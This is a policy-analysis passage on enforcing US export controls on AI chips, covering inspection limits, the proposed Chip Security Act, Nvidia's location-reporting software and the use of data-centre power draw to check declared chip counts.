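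The January rule did little to add inspectors. The Bureau expected it to bring in about 100 more applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, which included no time for visits to Chinese data centres. In 1998 China made such visits subject to its consent, which a certificate from the exporter cannot replace.

The Chip Security Act might make up for some of this. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the committee's version, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism for detecting diversion. Commerce could choose among inspections, company statements and signals from the chip. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the inspections are only "periodic". An owner who knew the date could bring the chips back for the day. The criticism is sound, and the 1996 supercomputer safeguards had already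 addressed the problem by allowing inspections on short notice.

A signal from the chip itself would be harder to evade, but the industry publicly doubted that it could work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's own staff had told him privately that they could do it, but he had nothing in writing. Three security companies that develop location technology also supported the bill, but they acknowledged that they would profit from it. Better evidence of feasibility came on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting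 out AI chips would have to install software that can report the chips' location for American audits.

Early versions could locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles, according to Tang and Tran. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not northern Vietnam from the Chinese provinces across the border. Tang and Tran see the signal mainly as a way to decide which chips to ask about, including any that stop reporting. Officials would need staff for these inquiries. If 2 percent of a million chips broke down or went offline in a year for innocent reasons, officials would have 20,000 explanations to check.

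Host governments could help by collecting evidence from sources other than the chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. A site with 10,000 H100-type chips should draw about 10 megawatts when busy. If its owner had declared 10,000 chips but the site never drew more than 4 megawatts, an inspector would have good reason to count them.
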